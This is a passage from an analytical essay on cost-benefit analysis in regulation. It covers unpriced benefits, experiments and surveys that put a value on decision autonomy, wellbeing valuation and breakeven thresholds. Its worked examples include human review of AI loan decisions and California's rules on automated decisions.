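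The experiments also differ from an impact assessment because Chang and colleagues matched the information in the words to that in the numbers. In an assessment, a paragraph about dignity rarely contains as much information as a cost table, so an official has a legitimate reason to give it less weight. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effect could reverse where people find it distasteful to use numbers, as in moral choices. An official who regards the right to a human decision as a matter of principle might react that way. The experiments make it plausible that officials give too little weight to autonomy, but they can't show by how much.

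### How often agencies leave benefits unpriced

American agencies put a dollar value on costs more often than on benefits. For the 2023 fiscal year, the Office of Management and Budget counted 19 major rules from executive agencies that priced both costs and benefits, ten that priced only costs, and one that priced only benefits. It named privacy and human dignity as effects that may be important but are hard to price.

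*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) examines all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. The agencies had fully priced the costs and benefits of only two.

| What the agency priced | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some of both | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
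| Neither | 11 |

Sinden (2019) studies the same gap in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*. The gap may be narrowing, as the number of major rules with estimates of both benefits and costs rose steadily over the four years to 2023, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs*.

Agencies issued these rules despite the missing prices. Of the 48 rules with some priced benefits and some priced costs, 44 had priced benefits that already exceeded their priced costs. The 36 with no priced benefits were usually cheap or required by statute. They cost an average of about $150 million each, compared with $750 million for the 48. An agency may therefore be able to defend a $120 million loan rule with a good written description of its unpriced benefits, but struggle to defend a rule that costs six times as much in the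 same way.

Longer-run figures make the pattern look weaker, because many expensive rules have evidently passed without a dollar estimate of their benefits. *White House report reveals tens of billions in new annual regulatory costs*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, counts about 208 rules since 2001 with dollar estimates of their costs but not their benefits. Together they cost around $94 billion a year, or about $450 million each, compared with about $700 million each for the 258 rules with estimates of both.

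But these counts include only rules that agencies issued. A rule that officials abandoned because they couldn't defend its cost is not in the data, and a rule that they weakened counts as a success. California's rules on automated decisions would count only as rules that passed. The counts also cover only effects that somebody listed. A loss that built up across forty banks and five reviews would not appear as an unpriced effect, because no single assessment would have mentioned it.

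Leaving a benefit unpriced can hurt a rule in court. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) limits on mercury from power plants because the agency had not considered cost before deciding to regulate. The rule cost $9.6 billion a year, and the EPA had priced only about $5 million of benefits from reducing mercury, all from protecting children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It had described other harms from mercury at length, including heart disease and memory loss, without pricing them. It had also priced much larger benefits from cutting other pollutants, but the Court did not take those into account. Although the ruling rested on the failure to consider cost, Masur and Posner think the ratio of 1,920 to 1 influenced the justices, and they call the failure to price the other mercury benefits fatal.

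### When a missing price helps a rule

Masur and Posner suspect that unpriced benefits hide both too little regulation and too much. An agency may choose a rule that is too weak because it hasn't counted everything regulation would protect. It may also adopt a rule that costs more than it is worth, because nobody can check whether the unpriced benefits make up the difference. Masur and Posner also think officials are embarrassed to admit that a rule's quantified costs exceed its quantified benefits, and are tempted to call a benefit unquantifiable even when they could estimate it.

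In 2013 the Department of Labor issued a rule to help certain military veterans find work with federal contractors. The department did not put a dollar value on the benefits, citing the passage on equity in Obama's executive order. Yet the benefits it described were mostly better matches between workers and employers, which economists can estimate. Veterans also had higher median incomes and lower unemployment than other people, so the rule may not have served equity. Another agency, writing a rule on disability discrimination, received research that valued workplace adjustments at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker but still gave no estimate.

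Agencies said that an effect was impossible in principle to quantify for only nine of the 106 rules, and cited missing data or similar difficulties for 77. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) accepts that some effects should be described in words, but criticizes agencies that neglect evidence they could have used. The same criticism would apply to a regulator who called autonomy priceless without finding out how many people ask for a loan officer.

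One proposed remedy is to treat every unpriced benefit as zero. The economist Robert Hahn used this method for dozens of rules in a study of 136, including rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from pesticides. The law professor Richard Parker objected that such benefits were plainly not zero. Hahn replied that using zero encourages agencies to look for better data, that any other figure would be arbitrary, and that officials should consider the unpriced effects alongside the total.

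Masur and Posner find each part of that defence weak. An incentive achieves nothing when the data don't exist or cost too much to collect. A rough expert estimate is less arbitrary than zero. If officials may override the total by citing unpriced effects, Hahn can't say they were wrong to issue a rule that failed on the total. This last argument seems decisive against using a zero to prove that a rule is bad. It also means that regulators can't justify a rule merely by mentioning autonomy.

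Parker thought the EPA had explained too little about a rule on waste incinerators. The agency wrote pages about how poisonous heavy metals and dioxins are, but did not discuss whether current emissions created a significant risk or how much of that risk came from incinerators. Assessments that mention autonomy can have the same fault if they include several paragraphs on the value of human control without estimating how much control the rule would preserve, which is what the regulator needs to know.

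Leaving costs unpriced can also favor a rule that reduces people's control. In 2010 the US Treasury required everyone who received federal benefits to accept electronic payment. It listed, but did not price, "intangible emotional costs" for people who feared or resisted direct deposit. Masur and Posner doubt that these costs would have been hard to estimate, and suspect that the Treasury thought them too small to be worth a study. The cost to any one recipient may well have been small, but the rule applied to every recipient in the country. Without an estimate per person, the Treasury could not calculate the total cost to those who objected.

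## Putting a price on autonomy

Economists have three main ways to estimate what autonomy is worth. They can run experiments in which people give up money to keep a decision, ask people in surveys to name a price, or measure how a loss of control affects life satisfaction. The estimates vary widely, and many measure the value of something other than what a rule on AI would protect.

### What people give up to keep a decision

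People often choose to make a decision themselves because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Researchers have to rule out that reason to find out whether people also value control for its own sake.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves. Participants first chose between running a project and handing it to another person, and stated the minimum effort they would require from that person to hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options should have been equally attractive. The economists then presented the possible payoffs from each option as a lottery, with no decision attached, and asked the same participants what each lottery was worth to them. On average, participants valued the lottery based on handing over the project about 17 percent more than the one based on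 keeping it, which suggests they had wanted compensation for giving up the decision itself.

The experiment in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) is closer to AI because participants could delegate to an algorithm. In each round, the 50 participants could pick one of two shapes themselves or, after seeing the algorithm's success rate and fee, let it pick for them. The right shape won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. The outcomes were random, so participants who chose for themselves were right half the time, and in the rounds with a prize their choice was worth £5 on average.

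Delegating was the better option in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29 percent of all rounds. They kept the choice in 47 percent of the rounds where the algorithm would have earned them more, but delegated in only 5 percent of the rounds where it would have earned them less. An algorithm had to offer an average of £8.15, £3.15 more than participants' own choice was worth, before they were as likely as not to use it. In the rounds with losses, this premium was £4.18.

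Overconfidence explains some of this, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57 percent of the time. Correcting for that belief lowers the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated sensibly, so they probably knew that keeping control was costing them money.

A premium of £2.50 is very large for a choice worth about £5, and an analyst should use it carefully. It is an estimate of the most that participants would give up. They actually gave up about £0.70 on average across all rounds. In an earlier experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite, people who could bet on their own quiz answers or on a partner's gave up only 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

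In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) used a much larger sample and a simpler method. They gave 1,422 people a series of choices between two lotteries and adjusted one of the prizes until each person was indifferent. They then asked how much each person would pay to choose between those two lotteries rather than let a stranger choose. Because the person had no reason to prefer either lottery, any payment had to be for the choice itself.

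| Participants | Share | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Net of those who would pay to avoid choosing, participants valued control at an average of 5.0 percent of what was at stake. The figure was 5.6 percent among the half of the sample who made highly consistent choices, so careless answers don't seem to explain the result. Some participants may have been reacting to randomness, though, since a stranger's choice is a little like a coin toss. The stakes were also tiny, with lotteries worth less than £1.35 on average, so the typical price of control was under seven pence.

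These prices probably don't generalize well to other countries. Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* used the same kind of tool in nine countries and found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread but differed starkly between them.

Participants in these experiments paid to make a decision themselves. Loan applicants can't decide their own applications even with human review, so the percentages don't directly measure what review is worth to them. If an analyst applied the percentages anyway and assumed that a loan decision is worth $400 to an applicant, control over 20 million applications a year would be worth $400 million at 5 percent and $4 billion at 50 percent. Either amount would easily justify the $120 million cost of human review.

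### Whether people prefer a human delegate

The experiments give little reason to think that people would pay for a right to human review, which replaces one outside decision-maker with another. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested whether people in France and Japan keep control because they value independence from other people, power, or self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly, and a loan applicant does not become more self-reliant when a loan officer decides instead of a model.

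People may dislike handing a decision to a person more than handing it to a machine. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average price of control fell by half. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting that let participants delegate to an AI or to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

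People would rather not make some decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) asked participants to choose between real donations that would provide a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants handed over the decision more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. One motive was to shift responsibility. Participants also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, which looks like an excuse for delegating.

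A loan officer who has to refuse people might welcome a model for the same reason. But a regulator can't infer from the officer's preference what the refused applicant has lost. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of a fictional layoff decision in which the people affected preferred that a human decide. An analyst therefore has to ask whose control a price measures before using it.

The experiments also leave out an applicant's ability to argue with a loan officer, which may matter more than anything else about the officer. Participants chose a delegate and then had no further contact with it. A better test would offer real borrowers pairs of loans that differ in interest rate, waiting time and whether they can contest a refusal. If borrowers accept $15 more in interest for a loan with the right to contest, the analyst has a price for roughly what the rule would provide.

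### Asking people for a price

Surveys can describe the actual right at stake, but respondents don't have to back their answers with money, and the questions must measure the value of that right. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents for 45 everyday tasks, including what they would pay for each agent. Respondents were more eager to delegate travel and communication than health care, and many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

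The sums respondents named are prices for a service, and they may already include a deduction for lost control. Someone who would pay $10 a month might value the convenience at $15 and subtract $5 for the lost control, or might value the convenience at $10 and subtract nothing. A survey could separate the two values by asking what people would pay for an agent that acts alone and for one that waits for approval.

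The wording of the question can matter even more. People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) found that the median American surveyed would pay $5 a month to keep certain data private, but wanted $80 a month to give a company access to it.

Economists have several explanations for such gaps. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The gap also grows when the thing lost has no substitute. A shopper who loses one brand of coffee can buy another, but an applicant who loses the only way to contest a refusal has no alternative. Some respondents name a huge sum to protest the idea of selling a right. But the law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, notes that there seems to be no gap for small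 risks of death at work (Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*).

Willingness to accept is the better measure for the loss of something people already have, because it starts from their present position. If a regulator proposes to end borrowers' right to see a loan officer, asking what they would pay to keep that right treats them as if they had already lost it and had to buy it back. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 accepts both measures but describes willingness to pay as easier to measure.

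The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose 20 million applicants would each pay $4 for the right to human review but would want $12 to give it up. A regulator in a country without the right would reject it, because it would bring $80 million in benefits and cost $120 million. A regulator in a country that already has the right would keep it, because repeal would save $120 million but cost applicants $240 million. The two countries would keep different rules even though their applicants value the right the same way.

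A serious objection to relying on willingness to accept is that it favours whatever happens to exist, so it would also protect AI tools that people have got used to. It is sometimes unclear what people already have. There may be no statute that promises borrowers a loan officer, for example, but they may regard one as a normal part of getting a mortgage. A regulator could reasonably report totals based on both willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and explain which it considers the better fit.

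Real offers would make the higher figure more credible. A few lenders could offer randomly chosen applicants between $2 and $50 to waive human review for a year, and record who accepts. People who need cash would accept smaller offers, so the lenders would have to report results by income.

### One person's price and everyone's price

Even an accurate personal price can mislead when a product's value depends on who else uses it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) studied this among American college students. Active TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on the platform, but they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

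Both answers make sense. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, so the app is worth paying for while others use it, but there is less to miss if they all leave. An economist who asks only about personal use would record a benefit of $59, although the average user would prefer that nobody had the app. The study covered students and a four-week break, and the answers about everyone leaving depended on students believing it could happen. It is still good evidence that people can put a positive value on their own access to an app and a negative value on everyone having it.

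AI tools that write job applications could create a similar trap. In a hypothetical example, a job seeker pays $20 a month for one because rivals each send out 200 polished letters, but would also pay $5 a month for nobody to have one. An impact assessment that used the $20 would count the tool as a large gain to job seekers.

The effect on other people can also be positive. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, comment on their proposed trades, or trade for them. More participants preferred the adviser (44 percent) than the AI that traded for them (19 percent), but groups earned significantly more only when the AI could trade for them. In the other games, people changed or ignored many of the AI's suggestions.

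Players who didn't use the AI also earned 21.6 percent more, because those who did made better offers. A player who insisted on trading personally therefore imposed a cost on the rest of the group, which that player's price for control would not include. This was a single stylised game, and in other markets an AI might exploit people who don't use one.

To handle both cases, a survey should include two questions: what a change is worth to respondents if it affects only them, and what it is worth if it applies to everyone. Only the second makes sense for joint control over institutions. A voter asked to pay for her own influence over the criteria in lenders' models might well offer nothing, since one person's influence has little effect. She might offer $20 a year for a supervisor with the power to change those criteria if everyone else paid too.

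### Wellbeing valuation

British officials can also price an effect without asking anyone about money. Under guidance that HM Treasury added to the Green Book in 2021, they estimate how much a policy changes people's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. A change of one point for one person for one year is one wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value the government puts on a year of good health, and the upper one from studies of how income affects life satisfaction.

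Suppose Britain refuses 500,000 loan applicants a year, and the chance to contest the decision would raise their life satisfaction by an average of 0.02 points over the following year. (Both inputs are invented.) The calculation is:

500,000 people × 0.02 points × 1 year × £13,000 = £130 million

The range is £100 million to £160 million, and an analyst would then adjust it for inflation.

Wellbeing valuation avoids some faults of willingness to pay that Sunstein (2021) describes in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. People may mispredict how an outcome will affect them, and poor people offer less money even for things that would greatly improve their lives. Wellbeing valuation counts a point of life satisfaction the same for a cleaner as for a banker, and it can use what people report after the event. This is an advantage when valuing loan refusals, which often affect people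 with little money.

The 0.02-point figure is the weak step because a difference that small is hard to detect. If answers to the life-satisfaction question have a standard deviation of two points, a survey would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Sunstein makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that researchers know a fair amount about how divorce or unemployment affects wellbeing but can't easily say what a slightly lower level of ozone does to it.

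The problem is much worse for diffuse harms. A loss worth £6 to each of 20 million applicants totals £120 million, but on the Treasury's scale it lowers each applicant's life satisfaction by less than 0.0005 points. Detecting it would take a study with nearly 300 million people in each group, several times the population of Britain.

If a regulator ignores a small loss of control because nobody would notice it, it should also ignore a compliance cost that adds $6 to the price of each loan application. Sunstein comes close to saying that small monetary losses don't matter. If a $900 million rule costs 200 million people a little over $4 a year each, he thinks most of them lose essentially no welfare. Ignoring small losses only when they affect autonomy would repeat the undercounting.

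Life satisfaction may also fail to reflect autonomy. In a survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, people cared about freedoms and self-expression as well as happiness. Someone who has adapted to having little control may still report being satisfied. Asking people how much control they feel they have doesn't solve the problem, because Freundt and colleagues found no relation between standard psychological scales of that kind and what a person would pay to choose. An advantage of willingness to pay is that people can include anything they care about in the price they name.

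### Three objections to any price

Critics of pricing often say that dignity or privacy "can't be quantified". Sunstein points out that this can mean three different things: officials don't know enough, money is the wrong measure, or no sum can represent that kind of good.

**Missing knowledge.** An agency may not know how many people a rule will help, or what they would pay for it. Sunstein replies that knowledge is a matter of degree. American agencies have long relied on evidence that people will pay about $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which implies $9 million per death prevented. That evidence is noisy too, since few workers know exactly how dangerous their jobs are. For the loan rule, valuations of $4 to $12 per applicant imply a total value of $80 million to $240 million. A rule costing $2 billion would be hard to defend on those valuations alone, though they don't settle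 whether to spend $120 million.

If the price of autonomy is uncertain, an analyst can still estimate the loss as a wider range. But the analyst also needs to know how much control is at stake. If two vendors supply most lenders' models and no one can say how far this reduces the public's influence, there is no quantity to multiply by a price, and a survey of what people would pay for "influence" won't provide that quantity.

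Sunstein imagines that people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. It would be absurd to charge them for this access, because equal treatment under disability law doesn't depend on willingness to pay. He is much less sure whether the government should value the access at $200 per person. The figure may be low because disabled people have less money, or because it doesn't capture how much their lives would improve. He suggests treating it as a starting point or a lower bound.

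Mistaken predictions and low incomes widen the range of estimated prices but don't make the estimates useless. Analysts can survey borrowers who have experienced both kinds of decision, give more weight to poorer people's answers, or compare the result with wellbeing data. But regulators can't use a price to decide whether to honour a right that the law grants regardless of what people would pay. If applicants have a legal right to contest a decision, a survey average of $4 is no reason to refuse them, though it can help officials choose between a telephone review and a meeting in person.

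When people put a low price on a right, though, a regulator should sometimes hesitate to require it. If lenders recover the $120 million by charging every applicant $6, applicants who value the right at $4 end up worse off by their own valuation. Sunstein raises the same concern about protections that cost their beneficiaries more than they would be willing to pay. When people pay for their own protection and understand what they are buying, a regulator needs a strong reason to overrule their valuation.

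**Goods that money cannot represent.** Jeremy Bentham wanted to judge laws by the pleasure and pain they cause. John Stuart Mill complained that Bentham had overlooked much of what people want, including "the power of making our volitions effectual", which is close to autonomy. Adding autonomy and an energy bill together may seem to treat them as the same kind of good.

Sunstein accepts that autonomy and dignity are different from money but thinks officials can price them anyway. A government that protects dignity will spend a particular amount on it, whether or not anyone states the figure. People likewise spend limited sums on their children's safety without thinking that safety and money are the same. On this view, a price only helps officials make trade-offs consistently.

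That is a good answer to the claim that pricing autonomy is always an insult, but it doesn't show that any particular price is correct. If a regulator spends $120 million on human review, that sum shows what the regulator was willing to spend. Using it as proof that the review was worth the money would be circular, so evidence of the review's value still has to come from the people affected.

Sunstein also allows for exceptions. Drawing on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, he notes that some decisions change the values of the person who makes them, so weighing costs against benefits may give little guidance. Giving people a right to refuse an automated loan decision is unlikely to change their values. Gradually handing most of a society's economic and political decisions to AI might, because people who grew up in that society could want different things from people today. Regulators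 would then have no neutral set of preferences from which to calculate a price for losses of joint control on that scale, even with more survey data.

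## Breakeven analysis

A regulator who can't find a trustworthy price for autonomy can use breakeven analysis, which Circular A-4 recommends. The regulator calculates the threshold, which is how much the unpriced effect would have to be worth for the rule to break even, and then judges whether the effect is likely to be worth that much.

### The basic formula

Required value per person = (priced costs − priced benefits) ÷ number of people affected

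If a right to human review of loan decisions costs $120 million and none of its benefits are priced, it breaks even when it is worth $6 on average to each of the 20 million applicants. If loan officers corrected mistaken refusals, and those corrections were worth $40 million a year, the net cost would fall to $80 million and the breakeven value to $4 per applicant.

An analyst can also divide by something other than the number of people. *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (Legal Planet, 2022) gives the example of a rule that breaks even if saving a sea otter is worth at least $5,000. Officials still have to decide whether saving an otter is worth that much, but that question is narrower than whether to protect wildlife.

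If officials have a price for each event but don't know how many events a rule will prevent, they can solve for the number instead. Sunstein collected examples from American agencies:

| Rule | Annual cost | The rule breaks even if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card readers at ports | $26.5 million | prevents one average terrorist attack every 131 years |
| Controls on sales of ammonium nitrate | $95.5 million | prevents one attack like the Oklahoma City bombing every 14 years |
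| Ban on hand-held phones for commercial drivers | $12.1 million | prevents two deaths a year |
| Safer loading of hazardous materials | $3.5 million | prevents about 40 percent of the relevant accidents |

The last threshold is demanding, so a rule does not pass automatically just because somebody has done the calculation.

The Home Office could have done the same for the police duty to record why officers looked up personal data, which took up an estimated £42.8 million of staff time a year. If a typical misuse of police data did £10,000 of harm (an invented figure), the duty would have broken even by deterring 4,280 misuses a year, or about one for every 16,000 look-ups. Critics could then have asked whether the duty, whose deterrent effect the Home Office dismissed as small, deterred fewer misuses than that.

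### Independence at five cents a visit

In 2010 the US Department of Justice revised its standards for making buildings accessible to disabled people. The department estimated that the revision as a whole had net benefits of $9.3 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, counting only the effects it had priced. But some of the revision's nearly 120 requirements cost more than their priced benefits.

One group of requirements gave wheelchair users enough space in single-user toilet rooms to move onto the toilet from the side, often without help. According to Corada's *WC clearances outswinging doors*, an expert panel estimated that this would save some users about five and a half minutes a visit, which the analysts valued at about 90 cents, using a rate of just under $10 an hour. The analysts had no dollar value for safety, independence, or avoiding stigma and humiliation, so they calculated what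 those benefits would have to be worth for the requirements to break even.

| Type of door | Net annual cost | Visits a year | Breakeven value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens outwards | $32.6 million | 677 million | 4.8 cents |
| Opens inwards | $19.14 million | 8.7 million | $2.20 |

The Department of Justice's *Additional benefits of water closet clearance standards* (2010) concludes that five cents "substantially understates" what people would place on these benefits, and that $2.20 "probably understates" it. The department based both conclusions on its own experience and judgement. Few people would dispute the first, but the second is more debatable because $2.20 is more than twice the value of the time saved.

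The department was right to separate the two types of door. Together they cost $51.7 million a year for 686 million visits, or about 7.5 cents a visit, and that average would have hidden the fact that one type had to be worth $2.20 a visit to break even. An agency should therefore calculate a threshold for each part of a rule that it could adopt or drop separately. California's rules on automated decisions need their own threshold because they were part of a package with $282 billion of estimated benefits from reduced cybercrime.

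### The prison rule

The Department of Justice had the opposite gap in its evidence in 2012, when it was setting standards to reduce rape in prisons. It roughly valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for an adult victim and $675,000 for a juvenile, but it could not estimate how many rapes the standards would prevent. It calculated that the standards, which would cost $468.5 million a year, would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the total.

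Sunstein finds the approach reasonable but says the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. A low threshold is not evidence that a rule will reach it. If loan officers confirmed every refusal without reading the file, the right to human review would give applicants almost no control, and a breakeven value of only $6 would not justify it.

### How to judge a threshold

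Sunstein suggests three ways to keep the final judgement from being a guess. The best is to find **bounds** on the value. The rule passes if even the lowest plausible value exceeds the threshold, and fails if even the highest falls short. An analyst might take the bounds from experiments on what people pay for control, after adjusting for what each experiment measured. If applicants value human review at $4 to $12 each, as before, a right that cost $40 million a year would pass, because its threshold would be only $2 per applicant. The actual threshold of $6 lies inside the range, so the bounds don't show whether the rule passes.

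Sunstein applies breakeven analysis to a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule's costs exceeded its priced benefits by about $200 million. He suggests that easier parking is worth at least $30 per car, and in a draft of his article he multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million, which nearly closes the gap. The correct product is $1.8 million, and reaching $180 million would take six million cars. An error in the number of units can change the result as much as an error in the value of each.

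Officials can also use **comparison cases**, in which agencies have already priced something similar. Sunstein notes that the EPA values avoiding an emergency visit for asthma at $430 and a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000. He proposes the value of preventing a death, about $9 million, as a ceiling for lesser harms. For the loan rule, an analyst could look at how much extra interest or waiting time borrowers already accept from lenders that let them speak to a person.

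Without bounds or comparisons, the agency can still state the conditions under which the rule would be justified. Sunstein admits that this may not settle the matter, and that an agency that goes ahead anyway is relying on precaution or a hunch. But if the agency states the conditions, the public can see which fact is missing, and later officials can check it.

Sunstein's example from finance shows that breakeven analysis sometimes achieves little. If a rule costs $5 billion and a financial crisis costs $150 billion, the rule breaks even by lowering the chance of a crisis by one in 30. If a crisis costs $51 trillion, as some analysts estimate, one in 10,200 is enough. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein still recommends the method to financial regulators. He disagrees with the law professor John Coates, who thinks regulators often lack the knowledge for cost-benefit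 analysis. For losses of joint control, the range of breakeven points would probably be at least as wide, since nobody has estimated what it would cost a society to lose control over its lending system, or how much any rule would reduce the chance of it.

### Farber's criticisms

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who can't estimate a value can reliably say how high or low it might be. Members of an agency tend to reinforce each other's assumptions, and people generally give too little weight to large, distant losses. He worries most about unlikely but very large harms. Suppose a rule requiring every lender to keep a second vendor available costs $100 million a year, and has a 90 percent chance of preventing a $20 million loss and a 10 percent chance of preventing a $2 billion loss. The most likely loss is far below the breakeven threshold, but the average is $218 million,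 more than twice the cost.

Sunstein's framework can handle this case, because he allows agencies to use such averages when they know the probabilities. But an agency may never have considered the $2 billion outcome. Farber suggests surveying a wide group of outside experts to make such an oversight less likely.

When the threshold falls inside the range, Farber mentions taking a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. For the loan rule, the net result per applicant runs from a loss of $2 (if the right is worth $4) to a gain of $6 (if it is worth $12). The average is negative only if the regulator puts more than three quarters of the weight on the worst case. The regulator still has to choose the weight, but the calculation shows how pessimistic about the value of human review an official would have to be to reject the rule.

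Farber also objects to the comparison cases. The $9 million for preventing a death comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, while the value of an otter depends on tourism, ecology and people's concern for animals. He likens this to comparing an apple's weight with an orange's colour. He sees no reason to trust an official's intuition on such matters over a bus driver's, and would rather survey the public. His point about comparisons is a good objection to using the value of a life as a ceiling for autonomy, but it is weaker when the two goods are alike and the prices measure the same thing.

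Farber's most practical criticism is that breakeven analysis encourages officials to treat a choice among many designs as a yes-or-no question. Several commenters on the prison standards asked for stronger ones because the proposed version passed so easily. The department refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious. Passing the threshold showed that the standards were probably better than nothing, but agencies are supposed to choose the option with the largest net benefit.

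An analyst can calculate a separate threshold for each step up in protection. Letting applicants appeal after a refusal costs $30 million a year, or $1.50 per applicant. The full right to refuse an automated decision costs another $90 million, or $4.50 more per applicant. A regulator who values human review at $7 per applicant might approve the full right at a total of $6 without noticing that the appeal alone provides $5 of that value. The full right would then add only $2 of value for the extra $4.50.

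Farber points out that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that breakeven analysis improves agencies' decisions. He also fears that a threshold can make a political decision look objective. Sunstein's best reply is that a published threshold lets outsiders see what an official must have believed. People can argue about whether human review is worth $6 more easily than they can argue with a paragraph on dignity.

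### Whether officials should name a figure

Masur and Posner want agencies to estimate the value of a right as well as calculate a threshold. An official who approves the loan rule must think the right is worth at least $6 to the average applicant, so the agency may as well publish its best guess. Masur and Posner would also require the agency to set up a way to test that guess after the rule takes effect and revise it based on the results, and they want different agencies to use consistent figures.

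Masur and Posner criticise the Department of the Interior for doing neither kind of analysis properly after the BP oil spill of 2010. The department put the chance of a catastrophic spill at one in 4,123 for each new deepwater well. But it did not estimate what avoiding a spill would be worth, or how much its new safety rules would lower the risk. By early 2013 the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion. These figures are rough, and Masur and Posner think officials could improve them, but they imply an expected loss of about $10 million per well. A safety measure that cost $1 million per well would therefore break even if it cut the risk by about a tenth.

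Masur and Posner acknowledge that firms will counter a published guess with their own estimates, and a weak guess may be easier to attack in court than a careful threshold. But a published guess would be particularly useful for autonomy because it would still be on record when a later government wanted to repeal the rule. Repealing the loan right saves $120 million, so repeal passes a cost-benefit test only if the right is worth less than $6 per applicant. An agency that had valued the right at $8 would have to explain what had changed.

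### California's threshold

California has roughly 39.5 million residents. Dividing the estimated costs of its rules on automated decisions by that number gives the following thresholds:

| Version of the rules | Cost | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, first year | $835 million | $21 |
| The same, if the rules covered a quarter of firms | $358 million | $9 |
| The same, if they covered all firms | $1,431 million | $36 |
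| 2024 proposal, each later year | $125–250 million | $3–$6 |
| Narrowed version, first year | $143 million | $3.60 |
| Final version, average over ten years | $45 million | $1.10 |

Firms would spend much of the first-year money on systems that last, so it makes sense to spread the cost over several years. Over ten years, before discounting, the 2024 proposal would cost about $5 to $8 per resident per year. In return, residents would have gained rights to refuse automated decisions and some profiling, and to learn how firms used the technology. A resident who faced no automated decisions or profiling in a given year would have gained little beyond knowing the rights existed.

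The median American in Winegar and Sunstein's survey would pay $5 a month to keep certain data private. If the rights in the 2024 proposal were worth even a fifth as much to the average Californian, or $12 a year, the proposal would have passed the breakeven test. But privacy and control over decisions are different goods, and the survey asked about a benefit that people would certainly receive.

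The thresholds are also too low, because the cost estimates leave out the staff who would make the decisions. If a million Californians a year refused an automated decision and each review cost $60, as in the loan example, the reviews would add $60 million a year, or about $1.50 per resident.

The narrowed version needs to be worth much less than the 2024 proposal to break even, but it also gives people less protection, so its lower threshold doesn't make it the better rule. In 2025 the board had to decide whether the additional protection was worth the additional cost, about $690 million in the first year, or $17.50 per resident. The agency could have published that rough figure next to a list of the rights that residents would lose.

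### Losses that grow

The basic formula compares one year's cost with one year's benefit, which is misleading when a rule prevents a gradual loss. The analyst then needs to include the whole period:

v₁ = (C ÷ N) × (Σ dₜ) ÷ (Σ gₜdₜ)

Here v₁ is the value each person would have to place on the loss avoided in the first year, C is the annual net cost, and N is the number of people affected. The discount factor dₜ is 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate, and gₜ is the loss in year t divided by the loss in year 1. Both sums run over every year of the analysis. If the loss stays the same each year, gₜ is always 1 and the formula reduces to C ÷ N, or $6 for the loan rule.

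Suppose instead that the loss grows by the same amount each year, so that in year 30 it is 30 times as large as in year 1.

| Years covered | Discount rate | Breakeven value in year 1 | Breakeven value in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | $1.14 | $11.41 |
| 10 | 7% | $1.21 | $12.13 |
| 30 | 3% | $0.45 | $13.52 |
| 30 | 7% | $0.56 | $16.75 |

If applicants would lose 50 cents' worth of control in the first year, a regulator using the basic formula would reject the right, since 50 cents is far below $6. Over 30 years, the right more than pays for itself at a 3 percent discount rate but falls just short at 7 percent.

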